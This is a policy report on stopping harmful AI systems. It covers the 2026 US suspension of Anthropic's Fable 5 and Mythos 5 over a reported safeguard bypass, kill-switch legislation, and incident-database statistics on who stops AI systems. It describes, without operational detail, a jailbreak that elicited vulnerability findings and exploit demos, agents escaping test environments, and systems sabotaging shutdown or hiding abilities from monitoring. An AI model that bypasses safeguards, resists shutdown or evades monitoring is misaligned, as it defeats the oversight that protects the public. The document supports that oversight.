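It is also doubtful that using a model is an export. When a user in Toronto sends a question and receives an answer, the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control it.

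In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless thought the order had a plausible legal basis. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

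The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers. It also considers another argument for the government, that a foreign company could train a copy of a model by asking it enough questions. But people can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

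Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, before a court had decided the question.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, gave the fullest account of the government's position. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed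 the jailbreak. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. This is a fair point, because a company that describes a model as too dangerous for the public should expect officials to take a flaw in its safeguards seriously.

Officials were already worried about who had access. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. It also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

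The administration thought Anthropic's response to the Amazon report made matters worse. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled the company's first position as "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". An official said the government left other companies' models alone because none of them reached the level of Mythos, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

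In July members of Congress asked Kessler whether Jassy's call had prompted the order. He answered that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, makes such assessments.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use what it finds, but programmers make such requests every day.

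Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

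The company also argued that officials had misunderstood what getting past a classifier means. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets around the block on such a request has obtained help the company intended to refuse, but not necessarily anything dangerous. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock many kinds of hacking help, would be much more serious, and testers had not found one.

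Anthropic wrote that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody knows how to make one that cannot be jailbroken. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic and the government contradict each other on several points. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue, and another says it quickly cut off the South Korean company when asked. Anthropic also says officials did not bring up Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

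### Who bore the cost

Anthropic lost revenue while preparing to go public, and the suspension also hurt its customers and staff. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their employees were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check contracts and internal rules before switching to another model. Foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to the models they worked on, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be needed to fix the problem. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost that tool for two weeks. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

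The damage was limited because the models had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them, and because Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" exaggerates the harm if most of those people could easily switch to Opus.

### The staged return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington within two days. Officials from Commerce, the Treasury, the White House and the National Security Agency joined the technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The models came back in three steps:

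1. **26 June:** Commerce let a group of US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
2. **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
3. **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

The more dangerous version came back first because Anthropic knew who was using it. For Fable 5, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

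In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These are promises about future conduct, and the public cannot tell from them what level of safety the models had to reach.

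### Whether the stop was justified

The government did not need proof of an attack. If it had good reason to think that Fable 5 was giving anyone who asked the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, finding out whether this was true was worth a few days without a new model. Some critics accept this. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz thinks there was no jailbreak, only the request "fix this code". But he also thinks the government needs the power to demand that a company take such a model offline, and that Anthropic should have complied when asked.

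The order was much broader than that. It covered Mythos 5, although the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards. It distinguished users by nationality, which has little to do with whether they are criminals, and it had no expiry date. Anthropic took about two weeks to develop and test the new classifier with the government, so a deadline of 90 minutes, or even several hours, left it no real choice but to withdraw the model.

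On the public evidence, the directive was probably a false stop, or at least a reasonable short pause that went on too long. The most important question is how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. If older models can write the same exploit, taking Fable 5 offline gives computer networks hardly any extra protection. The official argument is that other models fall below Mythos's level, but the relevant comparison is with what the jailbreak unlocked, not with everything the model can do.

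Anthropic's tests have a gap, however. They covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and do not show what a skilled attacker could have achieved with more time. The company also ran them itself. Three kinds of evidence would help to decide the matter:

- **CAISI's assessment.** Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler, however, pointed to CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk. If CAISI had found before 12 June that the jailbreak unlocked abilities other models lacked, the order would look justified. If it had not yet examined the jailbreak, the order rested mainly on Amazon's report.
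- **An independent repeat of the tests.** Outside experts could try to extend Amazon's technique to harder targets and compare the results with those from other models.
- **Usage records.** Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could check whether anyone used the technique for an attack between 9 and 12 June. Finding an attack would strengthen the government's case, but finding none in three days would prove little.

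Evidence that China had obtained access to Mythos 5 would support a different order, aimed at whoever had passed it on.

### How a court reviewed the drilling moratorium

*Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010) shows how an American court reviews an order to stop work across a whole industry. On 28 May, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling, which halted work on 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies ships to the rigs, and other service companies sued on 7 June.

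Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The judge considers only whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether it made the best choice. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman found that Salazar probably had not met this standard. The government had not explained why it drew the line at 500 feet of water. Feldman also questioned its assumption that every rig was unsafe, asking, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He criticised the Interior Department for wording its safety report in a way that suggested outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when they had not.

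The ruling did little to get the rigs drilling again. An appeals court left it in force, but on 12 July Salazar issued a new moratorium that was defined by equipment type instead of depth and had a longer justification. He lifted it on 12 October. The government's own study in September 2010 estimated temporary job losses at 8,000 to 12,000, far below the 60,000 that Perez cites, partly because many employers had kept their crews.

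Feldman's reasoning would count against the Fable directive, which banned two models for all foreigners in response to a report about one way around one model's safeguards. But a court could not easily have applied that reasoning, because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. Legion LegalTech therefore had to argue that the department had no power to issue the directive.

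For short stops, a right to sue afterwards may also provide little protection unless the court has to act within days. Feldman ruled 25 days after the moratorium began, which is fast for a court. A ruling 25 days after the Fable directive would have come on 7 July, a week after the government lifted the directive.

### The proposals compared

| | Systems covered | Trigger | Who orders the stop | Court review | Status in early December 2026 |
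| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Models that cost over $100 million to train | The developer's own written conditions, or a breach of the act | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Before a compulsory stop | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal, July 2026) | Systems built with over $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them | A serious incident that has already happened | The secretary of homeland security | After | In a House committee |
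| California recommendations (November 2026) | Dangerous AI models | An emergency | The state | Awaits legislation | No bill yet; the next governor has promised to act in January |
| Anthropic's draft (federal, October 2026) | AI models | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Before | Under revision |

**SB 1047**, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely and to state in writing when it would do so. The shutdown requirement would have covered only copies the developer controlled. No agency could have ordered a stop by itself, but the attorney general could have asked a court for one. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill,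 arguing that it would hold back innovation, according to CalMatters. He also objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, cut off particular users and report serious incidents within 15 days. If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, he could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. He would first have to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include:

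- sabotage of an order to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control, which can mean any case of a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is broad enough that it could cover an AI agent that changed a safety setting without permission, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they entered another company's systems, but the bill's text does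 not clearly support this.

New models may be exempt too. A company qualifies only if it earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the act would not have applied to Fable 5 in June, because that model had earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could correct this when updating the definitions each year.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January. His party elected him chair of its House caucus in November, which may help, but the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee at the end of that month.

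**California's 2026 proposals.** In September, two years after his veto, Newsom issued an executive order asking experts how the state could make sure someone shuts down dangerous models in time. The order gave no one new power to stop a model. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could limit AI systems that design their own successors.

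Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, could limit that legislation. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

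**Anthropic's draft.** In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

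The draft would protect companies well against an order like the one in June. A judge can act within hours, but the government would need to have its evidence ready. "Imminent" is a demanding condition, since a model might help criminals steal for months without a catastrophe ever being imminent. Anthropic also has an interest in a high threshold, especially after its experience with Fable 5.

Neither federal proposal would likely have authorised the June directive. The Kill Switch Act requires that an incident has already happened, and Anthropic's draft requires an imminent catastrophe, so neither covers a serious weakness that nobody has yet exploited. A better trigger for that case would be an independent tester's finding that a model gives attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere. The only permitted response would be a short pause.

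### Penalties, appeals and return

After a hearing, a company that defied an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act could be fined up to $20 million a day. A year of fines would cost at most $7.3 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, which would have no deadline for ruling. This arrangement is reasonable for a real emergency, because the company has to shut the model down before it can dispute the order. But a mistaken order could keep the model offline for weeks, and the bill provides no compensation.

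Unlike the EU's AI Act, the federal Kill Switch Act requires the department to verify that the company has carried out the order. But neither the Kill Switch Act nor SB 1047 sets conditions for returning a model to service or makes an emergency order expire. Under the federal bill, a company might fix the fault in a week and still have no right to a decision on whether it could restart the model.

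States can also go to court under existing law. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order against OpenAI. Courts usually grant such orders only if the applicant is likely to win the case and serious harm would occur before a trial. The company can dispute the evidence, normally before it has to stop anything, but a state that suspects a danger it cannot yet document may be refused an order.

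### Political misuse of a stop power

Many people suspected that the June directive was meant to punish Anthropic. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

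Scholars at two think tanks that favour limited government criticised the government for singling out one company. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the selective use of export controls against "a disfavored firm". The Cato Institute argued that if such limits were necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models too.

Other evidence makes a purely political motive unlikely. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no reason to want it harmed. Security officials were worried before the jailbreak came to light, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Still, past hostility may well have made officials less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another company.

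The power to order a stop can also influence companies when it isn't used. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, under a supposedly voluntary procedure from an executive order of 2 June. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The government may be right to want early access to dangerous models, but a company that fears an unexplained letter may also hesitate to criticise officials or refuse them an unrelated favour.

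Several safeguards would make misuse harder. The law could require the government to publish its criteria, give the company written evidence within a day or two, and test comparable models in the same way. It could also make an order expire after seven days unless a judge, after reading any secret evidence in private, extended it. Under this rule, a model would still go offline at once in a real emergency. The Fable directive would have lapsed on 19 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge that the jailbreak was serious.

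### Political pressure not to stop

Officials also face strong pressure to leave models running. When a leading developer has to withdraw its best model, investors and customers lose money and the wider stock market falls. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Others warned that restrictions would help China catch up. The critics were probably right that the danger was small in this case, but they could make the same arguments about a dangerous model.

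A mistaken stop makes officials more reluctant to order another. After June, an official with weak but worrying evidence about another model can expect congressional hearings and accusations of favouritism if he acts, so he may decide to wait. Incidents can push officials the other way. Newsom rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024, when the dangers were mostly theoretical, but proposed a stronger power in 2026 after dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments.

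### Whether anyone would answer for not ordering a stop

None of the four proposals appears to make an official answerable for failing to order a stop. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to. He must report to Congress if he issues an order, but not if he receives an incident report and decides not to act. Courts would probably refuse to review that decision under *Heckler v. Chaney*. The European Commission's power over general-purpose models is also discretionary.

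A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that could issue emergency orders, and would make certain company executives personally liable for some knowing violations, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The office's summary mentions no similar liability for the commissioners.

Fining officials who fail to act would encourage them to order unnecessary stops. Congress could instead require the secretary to decide, within a fixed time after each serious incident report, whether to order a stop, and to give written reasons either way. Inspectors general and congressional committees could later review those reasons, including any that had to stay secret. This would require few resources, and an official who ignored a clear warning could no longer claim that nobody had asked him to decide.

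## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

The Boeing 737 MAX and Claude Fable 5 cases are well known because they are dramatic, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone stops a harmful system. A large collection of incidents is a better guide. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains it on the model of aviation accident registries.

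### How Perez coded 1,400 incidents

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was not, leaving 1,213.
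2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Could anyone have stopped it and, if not, what was missing?

When the models disagreed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance, and he settled the disagreements about autonomous systems and physical harm himself.

He found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
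| --- | --- | --- |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or another part of the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The built-in "kill switch" discussed in public debate was the rarest kind of stop and worked in fewer than 3% of all incidents. Most often, companies stopped their own systems. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, including a Brazilian court's 2022 order halting face recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 came from private claims, including one in Italy over an algorithm that the delivery company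 Deliveroo used to rank its riders.

It is sometimes unclear who stopped a system. Perez counts Robodebt as stopped by court order, but the Australian government had announced the end of income averaging eight days before the order.

Perez also draws the line between a stop and no stop inconsistently. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez codes this as no stop because his rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, though it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. By that standard, taking the robots off patrol looks like a stop too.

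Some of the 972 incidents were also over before anyone could have reacted. In another entry from 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver. A crash like this counts the same towards the 80% as a biased scoring system that runs for years.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In 506 of the other 632, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make anyone use them. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

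One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used its scores for years in decisions about bail and sentencing, although journalists and researchers had documented errors and racial disparities. No institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending it.

Authority was the missing element in only 20% of the gaps involving physical harm (13 of 64), compared with 92% of those involving economic harm, 90% of those involving harm to society and 83% of those involving false or damaging information. This makes sense for vehicles and robots, because a car about to hit someone has to recognise the danger within a second or two, before a regulator could order a halt.

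But 18 of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm concerned chatbots and similar systems, mostly over self-harm or bad medical advice. A company can end a conversation at any time, so the missing technology was presumably a reliable way to detect the danger. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, his family alleges that OpenAI's software detected the danger hundreds of times. If all 18 were counted as legal gaps instead, there would be 31 legal gaps and 33 technical ones involving physical harm.

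Perez also sorted the systems by autonomy. The most autonomous group, which he calls agentic, includes driverless cars and robots as well as software agents, but not automatic emergency braking. His published rates and counts imply the following figures for the incidents without a stop:

| | No stop | Available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that are not agentic | 728 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
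| Systems that assist a human decision | 162 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 82 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 972 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents in which the system was not stopped, a means of stopping it was available and nobody used it, so better technology alone would not have been enough. Something needed to stop the system was missing in the other 35. That is fewer than half, although Perez concludes that the means of stopping an autonomous system are usually missing.

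People stopped agentic systems in 32% of the incidents involving them, compared with 23% for systems that assist a decision and 18% for the rest. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. He doesn't know whether people stop agentic systems more often because these systems are more dangerous or because people are more wary of them. Licensing may also contribute, since some of these systems are driverless cars whose permits a regulator can suspend.

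Perez classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop, and neither is a convincing example. In 2022 a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, but Cruise said it was moving to a safer place to park. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The data end before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test, so the data are a poor guide to how often newer agents resist being stopped.

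### How far to trust the numbers

The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most incidents had no stop, and two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

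Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 on whether a stop occurred, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. On whether a stop was feasible, the models' answers matched in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. The finding that most incidents had no stop is therefore more reliable than the division into unused and missing stops. When Perez resolved the contested cases the other way, the share without a stop rose from 80% to about 86%.

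Models from rival companies can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not guarantee that they were right. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had deliberately picked difficult and serious cases, so this does not mean that a fifth of all the codes are wrong.

The split between legal and technical gaps is the weakest result. Perez has no measure of agreement for it, and one of his rules settled many cases in advance. He coded harm from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads, which is a reason to call the gap technical. Legal gaps would lose their majority if 191 of the 506 were reclassified as technical.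 Of the 506, 236 involved false or damaging information, so reclassifying about four fifths of that group would be enough.

Finally, people are far more likely to report harm to the database than to report that they prevented it. An engineer who notices a fault and switches a system off before anyone suffers will rarely appear in it. Adding 1,000 such cases would raise the share of incidents with a stop from 20% to 56%. The database includes near misses but does not label them consistently, so nobody can tell how much they correct the bias. The 80% figure describes publicly reported harm, and the share of all dangerous systems that are not stopped could be much lower.

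### Whether the 340 unused stops were anyone's fault

Perez counts a stop as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, even if that person didn't know about the harm, had no duty to prevent it, or would have done more harm than good by stopping the system. The 340 unused stops are therefore not necessarily failures to act. A hospital that learned of a fault from the same news story that put it in the database would count, and so would a company that had ignored complaints for a year, though only the company is clearly to blame.

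The number of blameworthy failures to act could also be higher than 340, because some of the 506 incidents in which authority was missing probably involved such failures. Authority is often classed as missing when no outsider can force the operator to act, even though the operator is free to stop. For example, any judge who had doubts about COMPAS could have stopped consulting it.

To count the blameworthy cases, researchers would need to know when the person in control first had evidence of the harm, and how long the system ran afterwards. News reports rarely include this information. The Robodebt inquiry could establish both only because the commissioner had the power to compel witnesses and obtain internal documents.

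### Sixty-one public systems that governments cancelled or paused

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. They asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then studied twelve cases in detail, including Robodebt, and interviewed 23 people.

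More than half of the systems (32) were in policing and justice, and about half of those involved face recognition. Another 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud, and five with child protection. Most cancellations had several causes, so the figures add up to more than 61:

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
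| Critical media investigations | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| A critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Governments' doubts about effectiveness contributed to more than twice as many cancellations as their concerns about privacy or fairness. A system that works but treats people unfairly may therefore survive longer than one that doesn't work. But the comparison is rough, because protests and lawsuits are often about fairness, and an official under pressure from protesters may prefer to announce that a system was ineffective.

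Redden and colleagues do not count how often a system had already harmed people. The nearest figure is the stage at which the government stopped it:

- three during investigation or development;
- nine after a pilot or test;
- 31 after the system had gone into use;
- 18 by a ban or moratorium that appeared to come before any use.

Excluding bans, governments stopped 31 of 43 systems (72%) only after they had gone into use. Some of those 31 may have harmed nobody, and pilots can also cause harm. Some of the early bans may have been late too, since police in those places could already have tried face recognition through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI.

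Outsiders played a large part in the cancellation of systems already in use. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed an official review or legal challenge. Critical reviews nearly always coincided with critical coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the findings from that of the publicity they received.

The method probably exaggerates the role of outsiders. Researchers who search the news and ask campaigners will find the controversial cancellations but miss an agency that quietly dropped a disappointing product. Because every system on the list was stopped, the study also cannot show how many similar ones kept running. Perez's study, by contrast, starts from cases of harm, so it misses systems that people stopped in time. Neither study can show how often people stop dangerous systems overall, but both suggest that institutions and public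 pressure matter more than off switches.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check was stopped early, which is less common. The city built the model to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that staff could investigate them. Its developers left out nationality and gender, but in tests it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. They adjusted the training data to correct this and tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was little better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

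The city abandoned Smart Check that November, after spending roughly €500,000. It did not ask for more money to correct the model again, although people in experiments on sunk costs often keep investing. Stopping was unusually easy because caseworkers were still assessing applications, no budget depended on savings from the model, and the amount spent was small for a large city. A pilot is useful partly because it preserves these conditions until the evidence is available.

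### The Danish police intelligence service

An outside body can also find a fault that the public cannot see. *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, July 2026) reported that oversight had led to the closure of an AI system at PET, Denmark's police intelligence service, after security problems came to light. According to a social media post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*, the system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it. The post is weak evidence for these details, but such a fault would be serious in an agency that restricts who may see its files.

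The closure became public in 2026 but may have happened earlier, because the oversight body's report on PET covers inspections in 2025, according to a companion report by Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne (2026). It is also unclear whether the inspectors ordered the closure or PET shut down the system on its own initiative after the inspectors found the problem.

The inspectors did not have to wait for a complaint. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Årsredegørelse 2023* explains that they may examine PET's handling of personal data on their own initiative and demand any information they want. This power matters in a secret service because people cannot complain about a system they have never heard of, and journalists can seldom investigate it.

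### What remains after a stop

Stopping a system prevents new harm but does not undo the harm it has already caused. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for what a failed system leaves behind in an organisation, including false data, altered routines, lost skills, damaged trust and people still suffering the consequences.

Wrong records can outlast the model that produced them. If a risk score goes into a client's file as fact, the next caseworker may rely on it without knowing where it came from, and a later model may be trained on it. Switching off the first model doesn't correct the files, so someone has to find the affected ones and mark or correct them.

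The best-documented example of people left without redress is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit claims for fraud checks and counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of which had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authorities also removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but according to official reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The tax authority also caused harm by applying the law so harshly that a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit, and removing the model alone would not have ended that practice.

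Far less is known about what happens inside private companies. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon developed a hiring tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned from past hires, most of whom were men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project because it could not reliably remove the bias, though reports suggest that a reduced version remained in limited use into 2018. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations, which may have influenced their own preferences. Frimpong acknowledges that this influence is an inference, since Amazon has published no account of the aftermath and no independent auditor examined the tool.

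Older research on automation suggests that people who stop doing a task get worse at it and come to trust the machine too much. An agency that replaces its investigators with a model may therefore have too few experienced people left when it switches the model off. This is a good reason to keep some staff doing the work by hand, but neither the Dutch nor the Amazon case provides evidence that skills were lost.

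Frimpong proposes a checklist for retiring a system. The organisation would preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, investigate what went wrong and repair the damage. It would also give people a way to challenge past decisions and name someone responsible for the remaining work. He doubts that many organisations would do this voluntarily, because a careful record of past errors exposes them to blame and lawsuits. He would rely on regulators or public contracts to require it, and on protection for staff who disclose problems.

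Evidence of whom an AI system harmed has to be saved before the system is stopped, because some ways of stopping it destroy that evidence. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Rite Aid to delete its face-recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, which protected people from further use of their data. But deletion can also remove the evidence of whom a system wrongly identified. An agency could avoid this by having an independent body keep a sealed list of the people affected until they have had time to claim compensation.
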